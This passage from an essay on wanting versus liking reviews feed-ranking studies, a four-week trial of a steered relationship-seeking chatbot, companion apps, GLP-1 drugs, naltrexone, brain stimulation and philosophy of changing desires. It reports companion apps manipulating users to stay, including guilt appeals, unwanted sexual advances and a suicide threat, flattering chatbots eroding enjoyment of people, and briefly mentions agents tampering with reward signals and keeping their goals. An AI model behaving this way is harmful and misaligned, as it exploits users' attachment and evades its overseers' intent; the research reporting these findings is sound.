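### What feeds promote and what people say they want

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement. However, the experiment was about political attitudes, and more engagement does not show that people enjoyed the feed more.

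In February 2023, researchers audited Twitter's ranking algorithm by collecting the first ten tweets it would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that the user followed. The users saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. They slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets made readers angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, but also happier, by 0.12.

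So the algorithm satisfied people only slightly better than showing the latest tweets would have, though it did not fill their feeds with things they disliked. The audit covered only the top ten tweets in each feed. Its question about what people wanted to see measures considered desire rather than liking. Someone can laugh at a cruel joke and still say she would rather not see such jokes.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared X users' values with those expressed in their feeds in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In autumn 2024, 715 American users reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed.

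The researchers correlated the ranking of each user's own values with the ranking of values in the posts, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal. The average was 0.30 for posts from the accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for how strongly the algorithm promoted each value. People had chosen accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, and the algorithm tended to pick the posts from those accounts that matched less well. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

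Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm will show them more annoying posts.

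This is plausible, but as Epstein and colleagues say, it still needs a causal test. The evidence on people's own engagement comes from 961 actions by 149 users. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, reports that users engage more with content they disagree with. That claim is too broad, because it does not fit their likes and reposts. A mismatch with someone's values also does not show that she dislikes the content, since a person who values humility may enjoy celebrity gossip.

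Some people recognize a gap between what they engage with and what they approve of. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When they put together a news feed for an imaginary user, they chose better sources and considered the result more satisfying than a feed that maximized engagement. Choosing for somebody else may have helped, because their own attraction to the posts then mattered less. The researchers excluded people without such a gap, so the interviews do not show how common it is.

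A feed could instead rank posts by what people say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes experiments with 141 and 250 people in which users gave weights to different values and the software ranked posts accordingly. The resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. These results don't show whether people enjoy such feeds more.

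### Frequent checking and enjoyment

The studies of feeds compare behaviour with approval, but Ihssen and Wadsley (2021), in *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, asked about wanting and liking directly. They surveyed 358 young adults, mostly students at Durham University. Of these, 240 rated both their urges to use social media and their enjoyment of it. The table shows how closely each rating correlated with three reports of use. The questions about "problematic use", such as giving up other activities, come from the diagnostic criteria for drug addiction.

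| | Time spent | Frequency of checking | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Liking | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

People with stronger urges to use social media checked their accounts more often, but people who enjoyed it more did not. The urges people felt on seeing the logos of Facebook, Instagram and similar services, which resemble drug users' responses to drug cues, also correlated with problematic use (0.44).

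These results fit incentive sensitization, but Ihssen and Wadsley did not follow people over time to see whether wanting grew. Someone who notices that she checks her phone constantly might also infer that she has strong urges. Liking was weakly related to time spent, so enjoyment may affect how long people stay more than how often they check.

File, Bőthe and colleagues (2022) asked about wanting less directly in *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"*. They recruited 749 people in Hungary and asked which of four kinds of drug and ten activities, including social media, they had overdone in the past year. For each one they had overdone, participants imagined being about to start. They rated how good they would feel before, during and after it, and how much willpower they would need to resist or stop. File and colleagues treated willpower as the measure of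 wanting. It increased with how often, how intensely and how problematically people used the drug or did the activity, while liking did not change.

Needing willpower is a reasonable sign of wanting something strongly, but it also depends on how good a person is at resisting. The analysis mixes social media with alcohol, gambling, overwork and many other activities. Its main model includes only the activity with the largest difference between wanting and liking for each person. This selection makes a large gap likely, but it does not explain why wanting was higher in people with more serious problems.

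### Self-control and phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) examines what people do when offered help, whereas surveys rely on what they say about their urges. According to Brookings' summary of the research, also titled *Digital addiction*, the experiment took place in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. In one main part, the researchers offered people money to use social media less for a limited time, and the effect lasted after the payments ended. In the other, they let people limit their own future screen time, and use fell substantially.

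The payments had a lasting effect, which suggests that social media is habit-forming in the economists' sense. The limits are more revealing, because someone who restricts herself in advance, like the drinker who avoids her old bar, evidently expects to act against her considered desires. Allcott and colleagues estimate that such self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

They also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Suppose the true value of p in the invented example is 0.85, so that a visit leaves the user about 1.7 worse off. If she believes p is 0.75, she expects to gain 1 and opens the app. It then no longer follows from the model with two sets of preferences that an app whose visits leave her worse off will lose her as a user.

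The 31% figure depends on the researchers' economic model and does not measure pleasure. People may thoroughly enjoy an hour they later think they should have spent asleep.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot

Kirk and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about whether wanting and liking separate over time. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a pattern in these numbers, called a steering vector, that changes how relationship-seeking its replies are. Adding the vector made the replies warmer, more humorous and more personal, with more expressions of feeling and of interest in the user. Subtracting it made them more formal and distant.

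The researchers could vary the strength of this effect, and used five settings from −1 to 1, where 0 left the model unchanged. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings, and the warmer ones seemed more relationship-seeking without becoming much less coherent. The researchers could instead have instructed the chatbot to be warm, but users can override such instructions during a conversation. In simulated tests, a request for a different manner changed the behaviour of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, and that of steered models by less than a quarter of a point.

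The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 began the conversations. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned which setting each person got, whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered questions again a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

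After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on 100-point scales from "dislike" to "like" and from "boring" to "engaging". Both ratings measure liking, since "engaging" here describes the experience rather than clicks or time spent. In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. They did not find the warm versions any more helpful.

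The researchers measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about separation distress, which asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by about two points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. At the end, people who had talked to warm versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect of this kind.

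Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the relationship-seeking setting of 0.5 and fell at 1, perhaps because people found an extremely affectionate machine unsettling. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 other language models from 2023 to 2025, the newer ones were generally more relationship-seeking. The typical model from 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.3.

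The warm versions improved people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being) or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

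Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's wanting and liking had risen or fallen over the four weeks:

| Wanting | Liking | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 23.0% |
| Down | Up | 13.8% |

The researchers call higher wanting with lower liking a sign of developing dependency. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The researchers' figures imply rates of roughly 25% with a warm version and 21% with a cold one. Emotional conversations with a warm version produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with political conversations with a cold version.

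### Doubts about the trial

More than half of the fall from 11 points to 4 came from people growing to like the cold versions of the chatbot. Ratings of how engaging the cold versions were rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points over the month, while ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points. People did not lose most of their enjoyment of the warm versions, but the change is still a good reason not to train chatbots on first impressions.

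Sadness at parting is a doubtful measure of wanting. People are often sad when something they enjoyed ends, even if they feel no urge to go back to it. The increase in sadness also came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. How often people chose to open the chatbot would be a better measure, but participants were paid to talk to it on a fixed schedule. Their stated intention to seek companionship could be a considered desire.

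In the study's one test of behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing extra. 44% of participants said goodbye, and they were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after one session. But the warm versions as a group did not produce more goodbyes than the cold ones. The rate was highest at moderate warmth and also fairly high at the coldest setting. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity.

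Kirk and colleagues consider an innocent explanation of their main result, which is that early excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment deepens. They respond that such spouses come to feel better understood, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot each week, particularly with the warmer versions. This is fair, though four weeks of short, scheduled conversations may be too little to compare with marriage.

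The four groups also need caution because the classification ignores the size of each change. A person whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as one who came to find the chatbot tedious, and someone whose wanting rose a lot and whose liking rose a little counts as rising in both. Wanting and liking moved in the same direction in 63% of participants, so most people did not come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. However, the figures do not show how many changes were coupled in the strict sense.

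The researchers tested these groups only for an increase in the dependency pattern, which makes a positive result easier to get. For warm against cold versions, the p-value was 0.025, which would be about 0.05 in a test that allowed for a change in either direction. That is borderline, especially since they ran three such tests. The result for emotional conversations with a warm version is much stronger (p = 0.002) and would remain significant after allowing for either direction and correcting for the three tests. Those conversations are also closer to how people use companion apps.

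### The case for enjoyment

People can use something heavily just because they enjoy it. The largest group in the trial both wanted and liked the chatbot more over time. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems explain less than a third of social media use. The posts that people like and repost on X fit their values. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research in which users of Replika, a companion app, described something close to friendship, with emotional support and a sense of being understood.

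Against this, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier. These results are compatible with people having enjoyed social media, even if it added little to their lives overall. In the two-preference model, a user can gain plenty from the first few items and lose it all by staying too long. Other people may have enjoyed social media and then found something equally pleasant to do.

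As in the earlier case of music and scrolling, what a person loses by following her wanting depends on how much she likes the alternative. Suppose her liking for a chatbot falls from 7 to 6 while her wanting rises. If her other option is a television programme she likes at 4, she loses nothing by choosing the chatbot. If it is an evening with friends that she likes at 8, she loses 2. The trial did not measure how much participants liked what they would otherwise have done, so its results cannot distinguish these cases.

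### Newer studies of companion chatbots

No other team seems to have repeated the trial by Kirk and colleagues. *The User-In-Context Framework* describes a related four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which the form of interaction (text or one of two voices) and the type of conversation affected how emotionally dependent people became. People who trusted the chatbot or felt socially attracted to it from the start became more dependent. The trial supports the idea that a chatbot's design affects attachment, but a measure of dependence does not show how much people wanted to use the chatbot compared with how much they liked it.

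*Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows people who chose to use chatbots. Among the 331 who were still using them at a second survey, the number who described companionship as part of their use rose from 173 to 217. The study links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with other people. However, the rise in companionship use leaves out people who had stopped using chatbots, who probably liked them less. People may also turn to chatbots because they see less of their friends.

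Some companion apps also press their users to stay. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. The apps coaxed users to continue conversations, sent messages claiming to need their care, and pushed the relationship forward, sometimes with unwanted sexual advances. One user who suggested breaking up received a suicide threat. The study shows that such things happen, but its sample is too small to show how often. It also describes how a user may stay out of guilt, which is distinct from both wanting and liking.

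A chatbot might also change how much people enjoy everything else. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) concludes from five studies, with 3,075 people in all, that flattering chatbots make dealing with people seem harder and less rewarding over time. In the longest study, participants discussed personal problems every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that flattered them, one that was neutral or one that challenged them, while a control group used none.

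If that is right, comparing a person's options after the change will miss part of the harm. Suppose she gets 7 units of pleasure from talking to a friend and 5 from talking to a chatbot, and wants each as much as she enjoys it. After weeks of flattery from the chatbot, her desire for the friend's company and her enjoyment of it both fall to 4. She now chooses the chatbot, which is the more enjoyable option, but she gets 5 units of pleasure instead of the 7 she used to get with her friend.

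## Treatments and brain stimulation

Doctors can change what people want and enjoy, using drugs or electrodes in the brain. Someone who asks for help with drinking usually complains about the urge to drink, not the pleasure of it. Trials mostly measure how much people eat, drink or crave, and seldom how much they enjoy what they still eat and drink, so there is much better evidence about how treatments affect wanting than liking.

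### GLP-1 drugs and food

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal and that some neurons in the brainstem also make. Doctors prescribe drugs that imitate it, such as semaglutide, liraglutide and exenatide, for diabetes and obesity. These drugs slow the emptying of the stomach and make people feel full sooner, and some patients also say that food tempts them less.

*A randomized controlled trial investigating the effect of liraglutide on self-reported liking* (Coppin, Muñoz Tord and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the drug makes food less pleasant. The researchers gave 66 people with obesity either liraglutide or a placebo for 16 weeks, along with counselling on diet and exercise, and analysed the 44 with complete data. Before and after treatment, participants fasted overnight and then rated 20 tiny sips of chocolate milkshake and 20 of a tasteless liquid. Body mass index fell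 by 3.2 points with liraglutide and 0.6 with the placebo. The researchers had expected liking to fall too, but found no significant effect.

The trial could have missed a small effect. It also tested the pleasure of a one-millilitre sip on an empty stomach, not of a whole meal. Someone who feels full after five mouthfuls may enjoy dinner less even if the first mouthful tastes as good as before. Coppin and colleagues report no measure of wanting from this trial, so the trial alone does not show that wanting fell while liking stayed the same.

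Other studies suggest that wanting does fall. Coppin and colleagues cite research in which liraglutide reduced attention to attractive food cues. They also cite evidence that exenatide reduces the brain's response to anticipating a chocolate milkshake, and a study in which it increased the response to drinking one. This would fit lower wanting with higher liking, the combination that is hardest to find in rats. But nobody asked the participants how much they liked the milkshake, and a stronger brain response doesn't necessarily mean more pleasure.

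There is also evidence that GLP-1 drugs can reduce liking. *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* cites a systematic review of randomized trials in which the drugs reduced both liking and wanting for high-fat foods. *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* (Du, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of patients' experiences, reports that some patients find food less enjoyable as well as less tempting.

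Nausea could explain some of this. If a patient repeatedly feels ill after certain foods, she may come to dislike them, as rats do in taste aversion experiments. According to *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss*, GLP-1 alone can make rodents avoid a flavour in this way. But nausea is probably not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues describe experiments in which activating GLP-1 receptors in the brainstem made rats work less for sugar without showing signs of nausea.

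Du and colleagues hypothesize that discomfort may lower liking early in treatment, while the reduction in wanting may last longer in some people. They acknowledge that human studies have not clearly separated the two effects. The drugs probably reduce wanting for food in many patients, and they reduce liking in at least some.

### Semaglutide and alcohol

*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of semaglutide in people seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder. The researchers gave 108 people with obesity weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks, and offered everyone cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The number of heavy drinking days fell by about 12 with semaglutide and 8 with the placebo. Craving fell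 by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and 6.1 with the placebo.

People can misreport their drinking, but a blood marker of alcohol use also fell with semaglutide and did not change with the placebo. The craving ratings are less reliable, because people who believe they are taking an effective drug may report less craving. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones during the injections to hide which one they were getting, but 57% of those on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 7% on the placebo, so many could have guessed.

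An earlier trial tested people who were not trying to drink less. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave 48 people low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Semaglutide reduced weekly craving and how many drinks people had on the days they drank, but not how many days they drank.

Hendershot and colleagues also offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before they started, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Those on semaglutide drank less, but they were no more likely to abstain and did not wait longer. Semaglutide seems to have affected how much people drank after starting more than whether or when they started. A weaker desire for the next drink would explain this, but so would less enjoyment of the current one, or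 a full stomach.

In a third trial, 50 adults seeking treatment took tablets for eight weeks, and those on semaglutide had fewer heavy drinking days and less everyday craving (Kelley 2026, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*). However, the medical news outlet AJMC (2026) reports that the drug did not significantly reduce the trial's main outcome, craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory. That result matters because wanting, in the technical sense, is largely a response to cues. Klausen and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which exenatide reduced the brain's response to alcohol cues but did not reduce heavy drinking overall.

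Neither Klausen and colleagues nor Hendershot and colleagues list enjoyment of alcohol among their outcomes, but there are a few individual reports. One patient taking tirzepatide, a drug that imitates GLP-1 and another gut hormone, said he "became gradually bored while drinking" (*Tirzepatide reduced alcohol use in three patients with alcohol-associated liver disease*). This sounds like a loss of liking, but one patient cannot show how common it is.

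The trials give little sign that semaglutide makes life as a whole less pleasant. Hendershot and colleagues found no effect on depression scores, and Klausen and colleagues found a modest improvement in psychological health. But someone could lose some of her enjoyment of food or music without becoming depressed.

It is also unclear why people drink less. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* (Singh and Das, 2026) lists several possible reasons, including a weaker response in the brain's reward system, earlier fullness, nausea and weight loss. In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, people on semaglutide who lost more weight tended to have fewer heavy drinking days, but this correlation does not show that losing weight caused the change. Singh and Das recommend measuring nausea and comparing GLP-1 drugs with other treatments that cause similar weight loss. It would also help to have people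 in a laboratory rate how much they are enjoying a drink and how much they want another.

### Naltrexone

Alcohol makes the brain release its own opioids, which contribute to the pleasure of drinking. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, so it should make drinking less rewarding. The researcher John David Sinclair proposed that people take naltrexone about an hour before they drink. In his account, each drink is then less rewarding than the drinker has learned to expect, and her craving gradually fades.

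Suppose a drinker has learned to value a drink at 5, but with naltrexone each drink gives her only 1 unit of reward. Each drink moves the learned value a fifth of the way toward the reward she gets, so it falls to 4.2 after one drink and about 1.4 after ten. If she takes the pill but never drinks, the value stays at 5, because she has had no chance to learn. If she has the ten drinks with the pill and then one without it, that drink gives the full 5 units and raises the value from 1.4 to about 2.1. This is why Sinclair advised taking the pill before drinking every time.

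On this account, liking for alcohol falls immediately and wanting falls later, as with a taste aversion. But the account may overestimate how far wanting will fall in someone whose dopamine system is sensitized. If wanting is three times the learned value, as it could be in the model by Zhang and colleagues, ten drinks lower it from 15 to about 4, which is still three times what her learning about alcohol alone would produce.

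The psychiatrist Joseph Volpicelli and colleagues reported an early trial of naltrexone in 1992. Seventy men took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks after withdrawing from alcohol. About 23% of those on naltrexone relapsed, compared with 54% on the placebo. Among the men who had at least one drink, half of those on naltrexone relapsed, compared with 95% on the placebo. In a later study, they found that patients who drank while taking naltrexone reported less of a high.

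These results fit Sinclair's proposal, but they do not establish that craving fell through learning. Naltrexone might also directly weaken the urge for a second drink. In trials by Korb and colleagues and Soutschek and colleagues, a single dose of naltrexone reduced effort or wanting but not liking ratings, an effect that repeated disappointing drinks can't explain.

Naltrexone's average benefit is modest. Klausen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a long-acting injection of the drug led to about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than a placebo. The difference in their own semaglutide trial was about four days, but the patients and methods differed too much for a fair comparison. Results from a long-acting injection also can't show whether the timing of a pill matters.

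### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into their own brains. The effect was strongest with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front part of the brain. In later experiments by Olds, some rats pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for a whole day. Olds wrote of "pleasure centers", and many people concluded that the rats felt intense pleasure.

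But pressing a lever takes effort, so it measures wanting. The rat might press because the current feels good. Or each pulse might briefly make the lever more attractive, so that every press creates the urge for the next. A rat in that state could press for hours without ever feeling satisfied.

The way rats stop and restart lever-pressing gives some support to the second explanation. When experimenters turn off the current, rats often quickly stop pressing, and some need a free pulse before they start again. Hungry rats don't usually need a free pellet before they look for food. Rats also press a lever for current in the lateral hypothalamus, even though this stimulation does not increase their pleasure reactions to sweetness.

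Stimulation could still be pleasant in some cases. An electrode at another site might activate a system that produces pleasure, and a single electrode could increase both wanting and liking. Even rapid lever pressing can't show on its own whether stimulation increases wanting, liking or both.

### What patients reported

Patients can describe what brain stimulation feels like. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients from the 1950s onwards. His best-known patient was B-19, a young man with severe depression whom Charles Moan and Heath described in 1972. The researchers used the stimulation to try to change B-19's homosexuality, which doctors would now consider unethical. He pressed the button that delivered the stimulation as many as 1,500 times in a session and protested when the researchers took the device away.

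Heath reported that the stimulation gave B-19 pleasure, alertness and warmth, along with sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the pleasure was intense. They point out that the published accounts never quote B-19 saying it felt good, and that the current alone did not produce an orgasm. They think the stimulation may mainly have made him want to have sex and to press the button again. This is plausible, but a missing quotation is weak evidence that he felt no pleasure, especially since Heath reported that he did.

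Another of Heath's patients, a man with narcolepsy, said he kept pressing one of his buttons because it felt as if he were building up to an orgasm. He could not reach it, and he sometimes found this frustrating. He described some pleasure, but his account also shows how a person can keep pressing because he is not satisfied.

Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a similar case in 1986. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and found that stimulating it could produce erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and personal hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the device. She also felt anxious during stimulation. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, but soon demanded it back.

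Doctors use deep brain stimulation mainly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, though some have also tried it for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. An implanted device sends regular electrical pulses to a chosen part of the brain. In 2008, Thomas Schlaepfer and colleagues reported stimulating the nucleus accumbens in three people with severe depression. Soon after stimulation began, one patient, treated in Cologne, said he wanted to visit the city's cathedral, and another wanted to take up bowling again. Both patients described a renewed interest in doing things more than immediate pleasure.

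In another case, the current clearly produced pleasure. Matthis Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins described in 2012 a man who received accumbens stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When his doctor tried higher settings, he felt overwhelmingly happy, but he found this too much and preferred a lower setting. The next day he asked for a slightly higher setting to be a little happier in the coming weeks, and the doctor refused. The man wanted more happiness, but he could judge how much was enough.

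### Two kinds of wireheading

Wireheading is stimulating one's own reward system instead of obtaining what the reward was for. Artificial agents can do something similar by tampering with their reward signals. The patients' reports suggest that wireheading could involve either a wanting device, which creates a strong urge to use it but gives little pleasure, or a liking device, which gives a lot of pleasure but creates little urge to seek more.

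Suppose someone rates dinner with friends 6 for wanting and 6 for liking, and she does whatever she wants most. If pressing the button on a wanting device rates 10 for wanting and 2 for liking, she stays home pressing it and gets 2 units of pleasure instead of 6. If pressing the button on a liking device rates 5 for wanting and 9 for liking, she goes to dinner and gets 6 units, although the device would have given her 9. If the liking device ran automatically, she wouldn't need to choose it and could enjoy its effect during dinner.

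The case of the woman with the thalamic electrode is closer to a wanting device, and that of the man with obsessive-compulsive disorder is closer to a liking device. But real electrodes need not fit either description exactly. She felt some erotic pleasure as well as a compulsion, and he asked for more stimulation.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that real wireheading may create mostly wanting. Wireheads work hard for the current and get upset when they lose it. This behaviour is evidence of wanting, though people take it as a sign of happiness. He adds that several brain pathways can produce desire, whereas pleasure requires different opioid sites to act together. A person might therefore go to great trouble to get an electrode and then be desperate to keep it running without being happy.

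The small size of the hedonic hotspots in rats supports Alexander's claim that wanting is easier to produce than pleasure. But a surgeon could aim for a site that gives pleasure and adjust the current according to what the patient reports. His argument is a good reason not to infer happiness from button pressing, but it does not show that electrodes can't make people happy.

The essay *Wireheading Done Right* is more favourable, claiming that the bliss from stimulating the nucleus accumbens neither stops nor fades, and that people feel compelled to press the button when they are suffering but can resist when they already feel good. If so, an electrode could work much like a liking device for a happy person. The cases described here can't confirm this, because all the patients were ill. Their behaviour also can't show that the bliss lasts, since a wanting device could keep someone pressing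 just as long.

But the essay does not recommend just implanting electrodes, because stimulation that makes people energetic and highly motivated could also narrow their interests to a few rewarding activities and make them more impulsive. It considers blocking the brain changes that alter motivation, but says nobody has invented the necessary safeguards. Its author and Alexander have a similar worry about wanting, though they disagree about how much pleasure electrodes already give.

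Alexander also suggested that the gap between wanting and liking causes trouble for utilitarians, because utility reflects what people choose and they choose what they want. A critic replied that he was using "utility" in two senses. In formal theories of choice, it represents a person's preferences, whereas utilitarians use it to mean pleasure or whatever else is good. Alexander accepted the criticism. It doesn't affect his claim about electrodes, but it makes clear that choosing a wanting device doesn't prove the device is good for the person who chooses it.

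### What patients' choices show

People who seek treatment for craving evidently do not think that wanting something strongly makes it worth having. Klausen and colleagues enrolled only people who were seeking help to reduce, control or stop their drinking. These people still craved alcohol, but on reflection they wanted to drink less. The woman who begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator was also seeking help against her own craving, even though that craving later made her demand the stimulator back.

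This evidence comes from people who wanted to change, so it does not show that everyone would accept less wanting. In the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, semaglutide reduced craving in participants who were not trying to drink less, and agreeing to take part is not the same as asking for that effect. Hendershot and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of American adults with alcohol use disorder receive drug treatment, but they attribute this partly to stigma, limited awareness and the small number of approved drugs, so the low rate does not show that most drinkers prefer to keep their cravings.

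Some people put what they want ahead of what they would enjoy. One person who replied to Alexander knew from research on happiness that a calmer life, with fewer stressful goals, would probably be more enjoyable, but still preferred to have what they wanted. Someone with this preference need not obey every urge. They can choose a demanding career on reflection and still want to get rid of a craving for cigarettes.

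Whether people also want to keep their liking depends on their goals. Someone who wants to eat less still has to eat every day, so she has good reason to prefer a drug that reduces her cravings but not her enjoyment of food. Someone who intends never to drink again may not mind if alcohol becomes unpleasant, and may even welcome it as protection against relapse, but someone who hopes to enjoy an occasional glass of wine would have reason to refuse the same change. None of these trials let patients choose between losing only the craving and losing the pleasure as well, so how many would choose each is unknown.

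## Judging a change by earlier desires, later desires, pleasure or endorsement

A woman is deciding whether to take a drug that would end both her craving for wine and her enjoyment of it. She could judge the change by the desires she has now, by how well it would satisfy the desires she would have afterwards, by its effect on her pleasure, or by whether she approves of wanting wine. These are the earlier-desire, later-desire, pleasure and endorsement standards.

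The standards can conflict. Suppose she mostly wants to go on drinking, would lose some pleasure and would not miss wine afterwards. Then earlier desires and pleasure count against the drug, but later desires don't. If she also wishes she didn't want wine, endorsement counts in favour of the drug.

All four standards concern only what is good for her, not the effects on other people. Philosophers usually use "desire" for both a pull and a considered desire, and the difference affects some of the arguments.

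### Earlier desires

The case for the earlier-desire standard has three steps:

1. A rational person chooses whatever best serves the desires she has when she chooses.
2. Choosing to change a desire is a choice like any other.
3. So she should judge the change by the desires she has before it.

The standard gives a plausible answer in an example by the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and would succeed if she took the last tests. She could instead take a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot on Earth. Dorsey thinks she ought, for her own sake, to become an astronaut.

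But growing up also seems bad by this standard. Forrester (2024) points out in *The desire machine*, a paper in *Analysis*, that people tend to bring about what they desire. If someone stops desiring a thing, she is less likely to get it, which is a loss judged by her present desire.

Suppose a child values becoming an astronaut at 100 and cares about no other career. If she keeps the desire, she has a 1% chance of succeeding, so keeping it is worth 1 to her and losing it is worth 0. At thirty she might be a nurse who values her job at 80, but the child gives no weight to that. Judged by her present desires, she should never stop wanting to be an astronaut.

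This objection is strong only when none of a person's other desires favours the change. Someone who craves alcohol but cares more about her health can approve of losing the craving. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more. His present desires give him a reason to spend time with a friend whose lighter attitude he expects to pick up.

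The child, too, could accept the change if she wanted to be happy as an adult in whatever job she then had. But if she has no such desire, the standard tells her to resist a change that most people consider harmless. (Similar reasoning appears in proofs that some artificial agents would keep their goals.)

### Later desires and the desire machine

After a change, a person has to live with the desires it gave her. If a life is good for someone to the extent that it satisfies the desires she has while living it, she should choose the change after which her desires will be best satisfied. By this standard, the child is right to become a nurse.

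People reason like this when they say "I'll be glad I did it". Pettigrew notes that being glad afterwards shows at most that a choice was permissible, because someone who is glad she went for a run might have been equally glad to have watched a film. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, suggests comparing how glad the person would be after each option. In his example, he would be very glad to have stayed at home reading *King Lear* but only mildly glad to have gone to a party, so reading gives him the better evening.

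Yet expecting to be glad of a choice can be a bad reason to make it. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus that would make any child she conceives now extremely likely to develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and won't wish she had waited, but this hardly seems a good reason to conceive now.

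The standard also favours desires that are easy to satisfy. Suppose someone could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking. She will prefer whichever one she comes to desire, so the desires alone don't settle which is better. But she is much more likely to satisfy the desire for woodworking, which seems to be a reason to choose it.

Forrester argues that if easily satisfied desires are better, as this reasoning implies, the best desires are those the world already satisfies. He imagines a "desire machine" that alters a person's brain so that she desires everything that happens. She has no frustrated desires afterward, but she loses any motivation to change things and becomes lethargic. By the later-desire standard, she should enter the machine, though it seems clear to Forrester that entering would be bad for her.

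Defenders of the standard could accept this result and try to explain away our dislike of the machine. An earlier draft of *The Desire Machine* mentions this option and compares it to what some hedonists say about Nozick's experience machine. But anyone who accepts the result must also accept that a person in a terrible situation benefits as much from coming to desire that situation as from getting out of it, if her desires end up equally well satisfied.

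### Whether desires can fit together or fit their objects

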